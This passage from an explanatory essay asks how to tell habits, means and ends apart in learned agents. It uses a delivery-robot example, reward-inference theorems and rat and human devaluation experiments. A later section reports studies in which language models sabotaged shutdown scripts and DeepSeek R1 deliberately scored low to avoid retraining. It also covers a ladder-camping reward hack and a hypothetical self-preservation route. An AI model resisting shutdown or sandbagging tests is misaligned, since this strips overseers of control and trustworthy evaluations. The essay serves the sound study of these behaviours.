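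Solomon also reports that an avoidance response usually gets stronger at first when the experimenter punishes it with the stimulus that established it. In a 1961 experiment by Carlsmith, some rats learned to run from a shock and others from a loud horn. Both groups gave up running sooner when they were punished for it with the other group's stimulus than with their own. Solomon called this puzzling, and a simple actor-critic model doesn't obviously predict it, since a shock after running is a worse result than expected. A designer shouldn't assume that animals and robots unlearn avoidance in the same way.

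Avoidance can also acquire something to aim for, which is another difficulty for Turner's contrast. In some experiments a tone or light marks the safe period after a successful response. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* used a computational model to reproduce the finding that leaving out this signal speeds up extinction in females but not in males. The simulations suggested that the signal works as a reward for avoiding. If a green lamp always marks the end of the robot's detour, the robot might likewise come to seek the lamp. The apparent prohibition would then be partly a drive towards a place, and could chain as such drives do.

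### The fear of death

People avoid damage, and most also fear death, which they have never experienced. Shard theorists have used this fear as a test of how much evolution can build into a mind. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can know before training where in the network that concept will be or what form it will take. So the engineer can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a motive to it. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle with the concept of death, because a child learns it and stores it in a place that no gene could specify.

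Turner's evidence includes people who are blind from birth, whose brains organise their functions very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. Genes can more easily specify a response to a pattern of signals from the eye, for example, because the nerves that carry it are in a predictable place. He concludes that people must learn to fear death through simpler built-in machinery. He originally gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had overcome the obstacle. In 2024 he raised his estimate to 30 per cent, after researchers developed gradient routing, a method for directing what a network learns into chosen regions.

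The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that genes influence values far more than the theory allows. He cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in twins, which found an average *heritability* of 0.49. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait between people that is associated with differences in their genes. Miller added that political values have a heritability of about 0.4.

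These figures are weak evidence about whether fear of death is built in. If everyone feared death equally because of identical wiring, the heritability of that fear would be zero, since there would be no differences between people to attribute to genes. Learned values can also be heritable. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain shaped much of shard theory, suggested that people with different innate reward systems gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. One of shard theory's developers guessed that genes account for about half the variation in values, and saw no conflict with the theory. In *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, Fuentes and Bird (2022) deny that heritability measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture at all.

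Miller's better argument was that genes never need to locate a concept, because evolution keeps whatever genes build animals that avoid dying. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and Miller counted such adaptations as encoding a fear of death. Turner agreed that evolution shapes animals to be afraid when death is likely, but he denied that genes could specify a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. The two were partly arguing about different things. A spider doesn't need a concept of death to flee a moving shadow, and neither does a robot to avoid falling shelves.

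Byrnes doubted that humans have a hardwired fear of death, since some young children don't know that death exists. But he allowed that genes might encourage the fear indirectly, through learning. He also objected to calling the brain's reward circuitry "crude", and guessed that writing it out would take thousands of lines of code.

A later reviewer of Turner's essay suggested a possible indirect route. Fear circuits evolved long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old circuits. On this view, a learned idea of danger is connected to built-in fear from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes gain meaningful access to abstract concepts in this way.

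If the reviewer is right, a child learns the *concept* of death, but built-in circuits supply much of the fear. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* notes that some avoidance responses in animals are instinctive and transfer very easily to new warning signals. The delivery robot has no built-in fear circuits, only a number that falls when a shelf hits the robot. Human fear of death therefore shows at most that a learner with pain, instinctive fear and a concept of the future can acquire a general aversion to its own end. It doesn't show that penalties for damage would give a robot the same aversion.

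Unlike animals, robots can also learn from their own destruction. A person's fear of death has to come from other experiences, from hearing about death or from inherited dispositions, but an engineer can destroy a simulated robot thousands of times and update the same network each time. That robot could learn to avoid destruction directly, without pain or any idea of death. But its avoidance would depend on the features that preceded its destruction, such as falling shelves or the top of a staircase, and these might all be absent when someone reaches for its off switch.

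## Why the same behaviour fits several motives

Counting a robot's trips to its charger doesn't show what produced them. Turner and Pope concede that, in their own theory, different shards can produce the same urge. Several mathematical results make the problem precise, and a recent dispute about language models shows how hard it is to resolve in a real case.

### Three robots that recharge alike

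Suppose the company trains three delivery robots. Each ends up recharging whenever its battery is low and going straight out whenever it is high.

The first robot plans by predicting what each action will lead to, and it scores a plan only by whether a parcel arrives. When its battery is low, it scores recharging first at 0.855 and going out at 0.2, so it recharges. When its battery is high, the scores are 0.855 and 0.9, so it goes out.

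The second robot acts from habit. A low gauge reading triggers a trip to the charger, and a high reading triggers a trip to the door. The robot makes no predictions and stores no estimate of what either trip is worth.

The third robot also plans, but it scores charge as well as parcels. It gives a plan 1 point for a delivered parcel and 0.5 for taking the battery from low to high. On a low battery, recharging is worth 1.355 and going out is worth 0.2, so it recharges. On a high battery it has no charge to gain, so recharging is worth 0.855 and going out is worth 0.9, and it goes out.

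The planner treats charging only as a means, the charge-seeker treats it partly as an end, and the habit robot doesn't represent it as either. In training, all three take the same action in every state, so they deliver the same share of their parcels and earn the same average reward. Their designer couldn't tell the robots apart even from a log of a million training episodes. If the parcels stopped, the planner would have no reason to charge, but the other two would keep charging. Experiments can therefore distinguish the robots, but only in situations that training left out.

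### Many rewards for one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward it is pursuing. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, a problem known since one of the field's first papers (Ng and Russell, 2000), as Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The simplest example is a reward of 0 for everything. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the delivery robot's.

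Many rewards fit the robot's behaviour, even if we set aside the zero reward because it would explain any behaviour equally well. The charge-seeker's bonus of 0.5 could be 0.1 or 50 without changing what the robot does in training, because a delivery attempt ends the episode before the robot can run its battery down and collect the bonus again. The bonus could even be negative. If the robot lost 0.6 each time it charged from low, recharging would still be worth 0.255, more than the 0.2 for going out. The same trips to the charger therefore fit both a robot that seeks charge and one that would avoid charging if it could deliver parcels without it.

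### Paying for charge without favouring it

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a whole family of changes to a reward that never alter which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formula. First assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, with a potential of 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then replace the reward R with

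R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to and γ is the discount factor. This is *potential shaping*.

Suppose the delivery robot has a potential of 1 when its battery is high, and 0 when its battery is low or the episode has ended. Charging from low to high then earns a bonus of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. When the robot sets out on the next step, its potential falls from 1 to 0 and it loses 1. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.95, which exactly cancels the bonus.

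| Battery | Action | Original return | Added at once | Added one step later, discounted | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Recharge | 0.855 | +0.95 | −0.95 | 0.855 |
| Low | Attempt delivery | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| High | Recharge | 0.855 | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.145 |
| High | Attempt delivery | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Recharging is still worth 0.655 more than going out when the battery is low, and 0.045 less when it is high. In any environment, each potential that the formula adds at one step cancels at the next, so over a whole run only the potential of the starting state is left. Every plan from that state loses the same amount, so the plans keep their order.

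Shaping also leaves every action's advantage unchanged, whatever the robot's current policy. Since the average policy-gradient update depends on advantages, the robot would learn at the same average rate from the new reward as from the old one. Even a record of how the robot learned would barely help someone tell which reward its designer had used.

With the parcels gone, the shaped reward gives the robot no more reason to charge than to wait. Someone looking only at the rewards could easily miss this, because a robot that always charges when its battery is low gets positive rewards only for charging. A successful delivery on a full battery earns 1 − 1 = 0. But a robot that charged and then sat on its charger forever would lose 0.05 at every later step. Those losses add up to 0.95 after discounting and cancel the reward for charging, so its total would be zero, just as it would under the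 original reward. Nothing cancels the charge-seeker's bonus, so charging would still be worth 0.5.

Shaping can also make it hard to tell seeking something from avoiding its absence. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward rewards a robot for each fall in D, its distance from a full battery. If Φ = −D and the run has no fixed end, this reward equals a shaping term plus a penalty of (1 − γ) × D at every step, which is 0.05 for each missing percentage point of charge. A robot rewarded for charging and a robot given a small penalty at every step for missing charge therefore have the same best policy in every environment. An observer could not tell from behaviour which description was right, though here both treat charge as an end.

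### What mistakes and new places can reveal

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. If it sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, how often it makes them also indicates how much is at stake. The *Boltzmann-rational* agent, a common model of this behaviour, chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage under the best policy. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

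Suppose the planner and the charge-seeker choose this way, with β = 5. On a low battery, recharging is worth 0.655 more to the planner than going out, so it recharges 96.4 per cent of the time. For the charge-seeker the difference is 1.155, so it recharges 99.7 per cent of the time. A designer who knew the value of β could tell them apart by counting mistakes.

Skalse and colleagues proved exactly how much ambiguity remains when an onlooker has unlimited observations of a Boltzmann-rational agent. The onlooker can't detect potential shaping, because it doesn't affect advantages. The other ambiguity concerns outcomes that depend on luck. Suppose that instead of being rewarded for delivering a parcel, a robot scores 0.9 for setting out on a full battery and 0.2 for setting out on a low one, whether or not the parcel arrives. Each action still earns the same reward on average, so the robot's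 behaviour can't show whether it seeks to deliver parcels or only to set out with them.

Stranger rewards fit as well. On a full battery, one delivery in ten fails, so a reward of 9 for a failure and 0 for a success also averages 0.9. At a depot where half the deliveries fail, setting out on a full battery would earn an average of 4.5 from this reward, compared with 0.5 from the ordinary one. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour can have any average value in the new environment. The proof applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as the delivery robot's does.

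We can infer even less about the rewards in places an agent never visits. If a robot always takes the best action, those rewards can be almost anything, as long as they are not high enough to make going there the better choice. A robot that takes the long detour around the depot's narrow passage might be avoiding a penalty of 100 for a falling shelf or just a trivial delay.

Skalse and colleagues suggest combining records from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Records from a depot where half the deliveries fail would make it easy to reject the strange reward for failed deliveries. They couldn't rule out shaping, because it preserves the best policies in every environment. But if two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour everywhere, an observer who confuses them will predict an optimal robot's behaviour just as well.

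Ambiguity about motives is also harmless for some purposes. A company that only wants its robots to keep working in the same depot doesn't need to know which of the three robots it owns, because any reward with the same best policy will do. It needs to find out only if it plans to change the job or the depot.

Suppose the habit robot recharges on 99 per cent of low-battery occasions because its training happened to stop there. A designer who assumed it was Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 would conclude that recharging was worth 0.92 more to it than going out. The robot has no such estimate, and the calculation produces a number only because the designer assumed the robot's mistakes depended on what was at stake.

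### An agent whose rationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an onlooker can learn from an agent's behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. They assumed the onlooker knows the agent's policy perfectly and wants to work out which reward and planner produced it.

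Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove it, they choose a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward.

Three of their examples apply directly to the delivery robot. The first pairs a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of 0 for everything, which nearly describes the habit robot. In the second, the reward is 1 for whichever action the robot takes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so the robot seeks each trip to the charger for its own sake. The third reverses both the reward and the planner. The reward is −1 for whatever the robot does, and the planner always picks the worst action, so the robot acts against its own preferences at every step.

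Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, won't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any reward and planner that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The three strange explanations are almost as simple as the policy, because each adds only a line or two to the policy's program. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases has to specify more, so it should be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account produces another explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want.

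This part of the argument is less formal than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

In a sense, the strange explanations also contain the ordinary one. Suppose the shortest program for a robot's policy predicts deliveries and chooses the plan that delivers the most parcels. Someone can label that whole program "the planner" and pair it with a reward of 0, but the program still predicts deliveries. An engineer who could read it would have good reason to prefer the ordinary description, though the robot's behaviour alone would not give them that reason.

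Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a planner can be wrong in any of them. Someone who picks one reward that fits the policy and tries to maximise it can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one, judged by the agent's real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the onlooker needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many such assumptions.

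### What the results rule out

The results show that, without further assumptions, nobody can conclude that an agent had one motive rather than another from a record of what it did in a limited set of situations. If the trips to the charger are the only evidence, the onlooker can't conclude that the robot values being charged, nor can a critic conclude that the trips are only a habit.

Explanations that fit the same results can still differ in how likely they are. An engineer who knows that a robot has no model of its surroundings can reject the idea that it plans its deliveries. Someone who has seen the reward scheme can say which motives training could easily have produced, and someone who sees the robot keep charging after the parcels stop can rule out motives that would have made it stop charging. All three people rely on evidence or assumptions that aren't in the training log.

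### Mistaking a means for an end

Engineers want machines to pursue what people want, so they often have to infer people's ends from their behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when that inference is slightly wrong. In its opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

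They describe the mistake with a formula. Let r be the true reward of each state and V* its long-run value, which includes the rewards expected later. An inferred reward r̂ confuses the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where c is positive, k is any constant and β lies between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures mistakes.) At β = 1, the inferred reward treats everything that leads to reward as if it were rewarding in itself.

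Their main example has three states. An agent usually waits in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has only a small chance at each step of reaching a state that serves as a means, where the reward is −1. From there it can reach the end, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the large reward is 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer wrongly infers that the means has a reward of 5. Under the inferred reward, an agent that stays there forever gets 5 per step, while the full cycle gets about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average available.

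Marklund and colleagues proved that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion has this result once the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. They also showed how the confusion could arise from a common way of training AI systems, in which people choose between pairs of short clips and a reward is learned from their choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method treats their choices as based only on what happened in the clip. With enough comparisons between single steps, the method learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward.

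Someone watching clips of the delivery robot might favour those that end with a full battery, since a delivery usually follows. Suppose the learned reward adds a small bonus for every step on the charger, even when the battery is already full. A robot that never leaves collects 20 times the bonus after discounting, while one that goes out gets 0.9, so any bonus above 0.045 is enough to keep it there forever. The shaping bonus of 0.95 changed nothing because it rewarded an increase in charge and was subtracted later, whereas this bonus rewards every step on the charger and is never subtracted.

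Marklund and colleagues found a real case in earlier work on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward for being on the ladder was high. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they expect that learned rewards will rarely match their formula exactly.

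They also describe a hypothetical route to self-preservation. Suppose a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system's learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down. Shutting down would end those rewards, so the system might keep taking preparatory steps and never finish. It would appear to be protecting itself, although the person only wanted to turn it off.

### The dispute over shutdown

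In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models sabotaged attempts to turn them off. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin (2026) reviews the results in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it did.

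At least three explanations fit, and they correspond roughly to the three robots. A model may have avoided shutdown to finish the maths problems. It may have learned a general habit of working around obstacles. Palisade suggested that such a habit could result from training on maths and coding tasks that mainly rewards right answers. Or the model may have sought to keep running as an end in itself.

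Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* favours the first explanation, that unclear instructions cause the behaviour. Its researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once, so looking at a file first counted as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs when nothing mentioned shutdown in advance, and in 84 per cent when the instructions warned it of shutdown and told it to comply. In the failures they examined, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress.

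The researchers then made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and compliance rose to 100 per cent. It stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. In a further test, the researchers restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

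The last test is the most informative about motive. Once its task is finished, a model that resists shutdown only to complete the task has no reason to resist, while a model that seeks to keep running has as much reason as before. But complying every time doesn't prove that a model has no such motive. A model that gave 2 points to any plan that kept it running and 3 to any plan that obeyed an instruction would also comply every time. Google DeepMind therefore allows for a mild preference for self-preservation, and concludes that the test's results depend too much on its wording to measure one.

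In Palisade's October 2025 follow-up, according to Chin, clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models but did not end it, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 per cent of runs. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. A model that sought to keep running would behave this way, but there are other explanations. The dramatic warning might make the scene look more like a puzzle, and Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's wording, so phrasing explains at least part of the difference between the two groups' results.

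One reader doubted that unclear instructions explained the results. A model might recognise that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, but give more weight to an explicit order to allow it. The data would look the same under either explanation, but in this case the model would still be reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task from one that has a drive to preserve itself across tasks. The reader answered that this made little difference to the danger, since almost any long task gives a model a reason to keep running. The researcher thought it made a large difference, because a designer who can set a model's goals through instructions can also limit how it pursues them. By then they disagreed mainly about how far instructions can control future models, which the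 shutdown tests were not designed to measure.

Chin attributes the behaviour to the pursuit of goals, not to survival instincts. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a survival drive isn't needed to explain it. Chin also reports that a robot Palisade tested in December 2025 sometimes resisted shutdown despite instructions to allow it. Testing a physical machine instead of a chat program doesn't help to identify the motive.

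Gerson and Aditya found a similar problem in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026). In their test, a model read that it would not be deployed, and would lose some of its knowledge, if it scored above 50 per cent in arithmetic. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly in about 60 per cent of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself. But R1 also read that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and it often took this to mean that they wanted a low score. Two different sets of changes to the wording reduced the rate to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to 0.

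Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion entirely explained the low scores, but their changes did more than clear up confusion. One marked the passage about the consequences of a high score for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. A model trying to protect itself might also have stopped underperforming if it no longer took the threat seriously.

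The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* also notes that behaviour which seems concerning in tests of this kind often has a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the choice between such explanations as a research problem of its own. Since nobody can check a model's motive directly, its researchers accept an explanation only when independent experiments support it. They read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the situation to see which motive predicts what the model does next.

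## Tests that separate a habit, a means and an end

An engineer can't tell from a log of ordinary deliveries whether a robot is the planner, the habit robot or the charge-seeker. She can learn more by changing the depot in ways that should make the three behave differently, or by changing the signals inside the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the results, but the tests can help her choose between a few explanations that already seem plausible.

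### Devaluation and contingency

Psychologists had the same problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to eat, or the food may only have strengthened a reflex to press. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: the animal knows what its response leads to, and it wants that outcome at the time.

A *devaluation test* changes how much the animal wants the outcome. In the standard version, which Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981, rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then take the lever away and give the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats refuse the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it doesn't associate them. Finally, the researchers give the lever back, but pressing it no longer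 delivers anything.

The lever delivers no pellets during the test, so a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it sick. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a reflex would weaken. A rat that presses less than the controls was pressing at least partly for the food. If devaluation makes no difference, researchers usually call the response a habit.

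A *contingency test* breaks the link between a response and its outcome without changing how attractive the outcome is. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding prevents a reward that would otherwise arrive. An animal that responds to get the reward should stop, while one that responds from habit should mostly carry on.

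Both tests have equivalents for the delivery robot. Ending the deliveries makes a charged battery useless for its original purpose, and disconnecting the charger breaks the link between docking and charging.

### How much training makes a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depends on how long the rats have trained. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) states that devaluation reduced lever-pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but had no effect on rats that had earned 500. This supports a common view that behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with practice.

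The amount of practice doesn't fully explain whether a habit forms, though. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can earn pellets throughout a session can form a habit after about 360. The rats had earned pellets during only half the tones. When the researchers made a pellet available during every tone, a habit formed with the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to a behavior once its reward is predictable.

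The rule for earning rewards also affects whether a behavior becomes a habit. In a 1983 experiment that Steinfeld describes, rats rewarded for making a certain number of presses stayed goal-directed, while equally trained rats rewarded for the first press after a certain time formed a habit.

These numbers don't transfer to robots. From its first update onwards, a policy-gradient robot with no planner has only stored responses. A robot that gradually copies its planner's choices into a stored policy might shift from planning to stored responses, but we can't estimate from the rat experiments how many trips that would take.

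### Five attempts with people

By 2018, only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009) with 31 participants, had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to find the effect, including two attempted replications of the 2009 experiment.

| Participants | Task | Training compared | How an outcome lost its value |
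|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press foot pedals to avoid shocks | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Press foot pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press keys to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins began to cost points |
| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
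| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In all five experiments, people reduced their responses for the devalued outcome more than their responses for the other outcome. In the shock experiment, for example, pedal presses fell by an average of 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and 2 per cent for the other wrist. Longer training did not reliably reduce this difference. In the noise experiment, people trained with 96 trials per cue were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than people trained with 48.

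The evidence that training had no effect is modest. In the last three experiments, the data favoured a model without the effect by a factor of about 4. In the shock experiment the factor was less than 2, and in the noise experiment the data slightly favoured a model with the effect. As de Wit and colleagues acknowledge, the training may also have been too short, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average to form a habit.

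Another explanation, from Bouton, is that habits formed but something in the procedure switched them off. In his laboratory, rats' habitual behavior became goal-directed again after their usual pellets unexpectedly changed from grain to sucrose, or after they got an unexpected meal of a different food shortly before the test. The rats had evidently kept their goal-directed knowledge after the habit formed.

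More recent results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's phones and found that longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and rewards than the others, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero and colleagues reported in 2025 that the contingency test failed to detect habits in people.

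### What an unchanged response means

A drop in responding after devaluation is positive evidence that the animal was acting for the outcome. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence for a habit because, as *Stimulus control of habits* points out, inferring a habit from it means treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The test may have been too small, or the devaluation may not have worked.

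Even when devaluing an outcome reliably fails to change behavior, the cause could be a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which researchers had taken as a sign of excessive habit. But de Wit and colleagues cite a study in which these failures correlated with how well patients knew which response produced which outcome, not with how well they knew which response went with which cue. The patients may have had ordinary habits that they were less able to override.

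Some researchers try to measure the two kinds of control separately with the *two-step task*. Each first choice usually leads to one of two further choices, but occasionally to the other. When a reward follows one of these rare switches, a learner that just strengthens rewarded actions will tend to repeat its first choice. A learner that uses a model of the task will tend to change it, because the other option more often leads to where the reward was. Two studies found that people who relied more on a model adjusted better to devaluation, while the strength of the simpler kind of learning made no difference. Failing a devaluation test may therefore indicate little more than poor planning.

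A robot that keeps charging after the parcels stop could have a strong recharging reflex, or a weak one that stays in control because the robot plans poorly.

### Habits and their surroundings

*Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2014) tested how well habits and goal-directed actions carry over to new places. In the most relevant experiment, as Steinfeld describes it, rats had moderate or extensive training in pressing a lever for pellets in one box. Half of each group then learned to associate the pellets with sickness. The researchers tested every rat in the training box and in another box with different smells, floors and walls, where the rat had spent time but never pressed a lever.

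All the groups pressed less in the new box. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the moderately trained rats, and by the same amount in both boxes. Thrailkill and Bouton treated these rats' pressing as the sum of a goal-directed part, which devaluation removes, and a habitual part, which remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, devaluation cuts pressing from 20 to 12 times a minute in the old box and from 15 to 7 in the new one. The goal-directed part is 8 in both boxes, while the habitual part falls from 12 to 7, so on this reading the new box weakened only the habit.

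That conclusion depends on adding the two parts. Proportionally, devaluation removes 40 per cent of the pressing in the old box and 53 per cent in the new one, so its effect isn't constant. Steinfeld's own experiments provide evidence that doesn't need the subtraction. His rats had a little training in one box and then much more in a second. After devaluation, they kept pressing in the second box, as if from habit. They pressed less in the first box and in a third where they had never pressed before, so the response was goal-directed outside the box where it had become a habit.

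An engineer who tests a robot in a laboratory could therefore miss a habit that controls it in the depot. This risk applies mainly to robots with both a planner and stored responses, since a robot with only stored responses has no goal-directed control to switch to.

### Five changes to the depot

The table gives the predicted behaviour of the three robots when the engineer changes one thing at a time. Their weights are frozen, each trip to the charger carries a penalty of 0.01, and the battery is low unless otherwise noted.

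| Change | Planner | Charge-seeker | Habit robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries end, and the robot can tell | Stays where it is | Charges | Charges |
| The charger is dead, and the robot can tell | Goes out uncharged | Goes out uncharged | Drives to the dead charger |
| The gauge sticks at "low" on a full battery | Charges | Charges | Charges |
| The gauge sticks, and the robot can tell | Goes out | Goes out | Charges |
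| The charger moves, and the robot knows where | Drives to the new place | Drives to the new place | Depends on the habit |
| Charging first means losing the parcel | Goes out uncharged | Charges | Charges |

"The robot can tell" means that the robot has received the information in a form a planner could use. The habit robot may receive the same information, but nothing in it connects that information to its response.

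Ending the deliveries and giving the robot a dead charger together show whether it charges from habit, as a means or as an end. If it stops charging when the deliveries end, charging was a means. If it keeps charging after the deliveries end but doesn't try to use a dead charger, charging was at least partly an end. If it keeps going to the charger in both cases, it was acting from habit.

A battery gauge stuck on low can help separate a reflex from planning only if the robot has other evidence that its battery is full. Otherwise, a planner that relies on its gauge would keep docking, just as a reflex would make it do. When the robot has that other evidence, the test resembles feeding a rat until it is full and putting it back in front of the lever, because the usual cue is present but the outcome has no current value.

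Moving the charger can also mislead. A habit robot that stored a fixed series of turns would drive to the old place. One that learned to approach anything that looks like a charger would go to the new place if it could see it, as the planner would. Varying the charger's distance is more revealing. If the charger is *k* steps away instead of one, charging first is worth 0.95ᵏ × 0.9 to the planner, ignoring the small cost of the trip. This stays above the 0.2 for going out uncharged until the charger is 30 steps away. The charge-seeker also gets its bonus of 0.5, so it would still choose a charger 38 steps away. Between 30 and 38 steps, the two robots would make different choices while deliveries continued as usual.

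The last row depends on the robot's chance of delivering the parcel without charging. If that chance is 20 per cent, the charge-seeker prefers its bonus of 0.5 and charges. If it is 60 per cent, the charge-seeker goes out. The planner goes out in both cases and the habit robot charges in both, so varying the chance can separate all three. But a charge-seeker with a bonus of 50 would always charge, like the habit robot, and one with a bonus of 0.1 would look like the planner in both tests. The engineer would need the dead charger to identify the first and a lower chance of delivery to identify the second.

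### When a planner keeps charging

Suppose the deliveries have ended, but the planner still assigns a probability *q* to another parcel arriving. It values a trip to the charger at 0.855*q* − 0.01, so it will charge rather than wait whenever *q* is above about 1.2 per cent. It would then fail the devaluation test even though it treats charging purely as a means.

Researchers can ask people whether the devaluation worked. After the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues had participants rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that the cue for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. Their ratings averaged about 86 after short training and 83 after long training, so training length hadn't affected their understanding. An engineer needs an equivalent check on the robot, such as reading its predictions or giving it further evidence that the parcels have stopped. The dead charger also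 helps, because a planner that wrongly expects parcels should ignore it, while the habit robot should still drive to it.

The planner that looks only one step ahead, and so keeps charging after deliveries end, is harder to identify because it ignores a dead charger, just as the charge-seeker does. However, its stored value for a full battery is only an outdated estimate of future deliveries.

Further learning can separate these two. Suppose the engineer turns learning back on and repeatedly sends the robot out to find no parcels. Each failure lowers the stored value, until charging is no longer worth the trip. The charge-seeker would keep charging, because its bonus doesn't depend on finding parcels. The engineer should fill the battery by hand between these outings so that the robot doesn't use the charger, since unrewarded trips to the charger could also weaken a habit.

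### Testing artificial agents

Some experiments on artificial agents already resemble devaluation tests. In a game used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent kept collecting useless keys. A version in which touching a key failed to collect it could help show whether the agent was seeking keys or just reacting to the sight of them.

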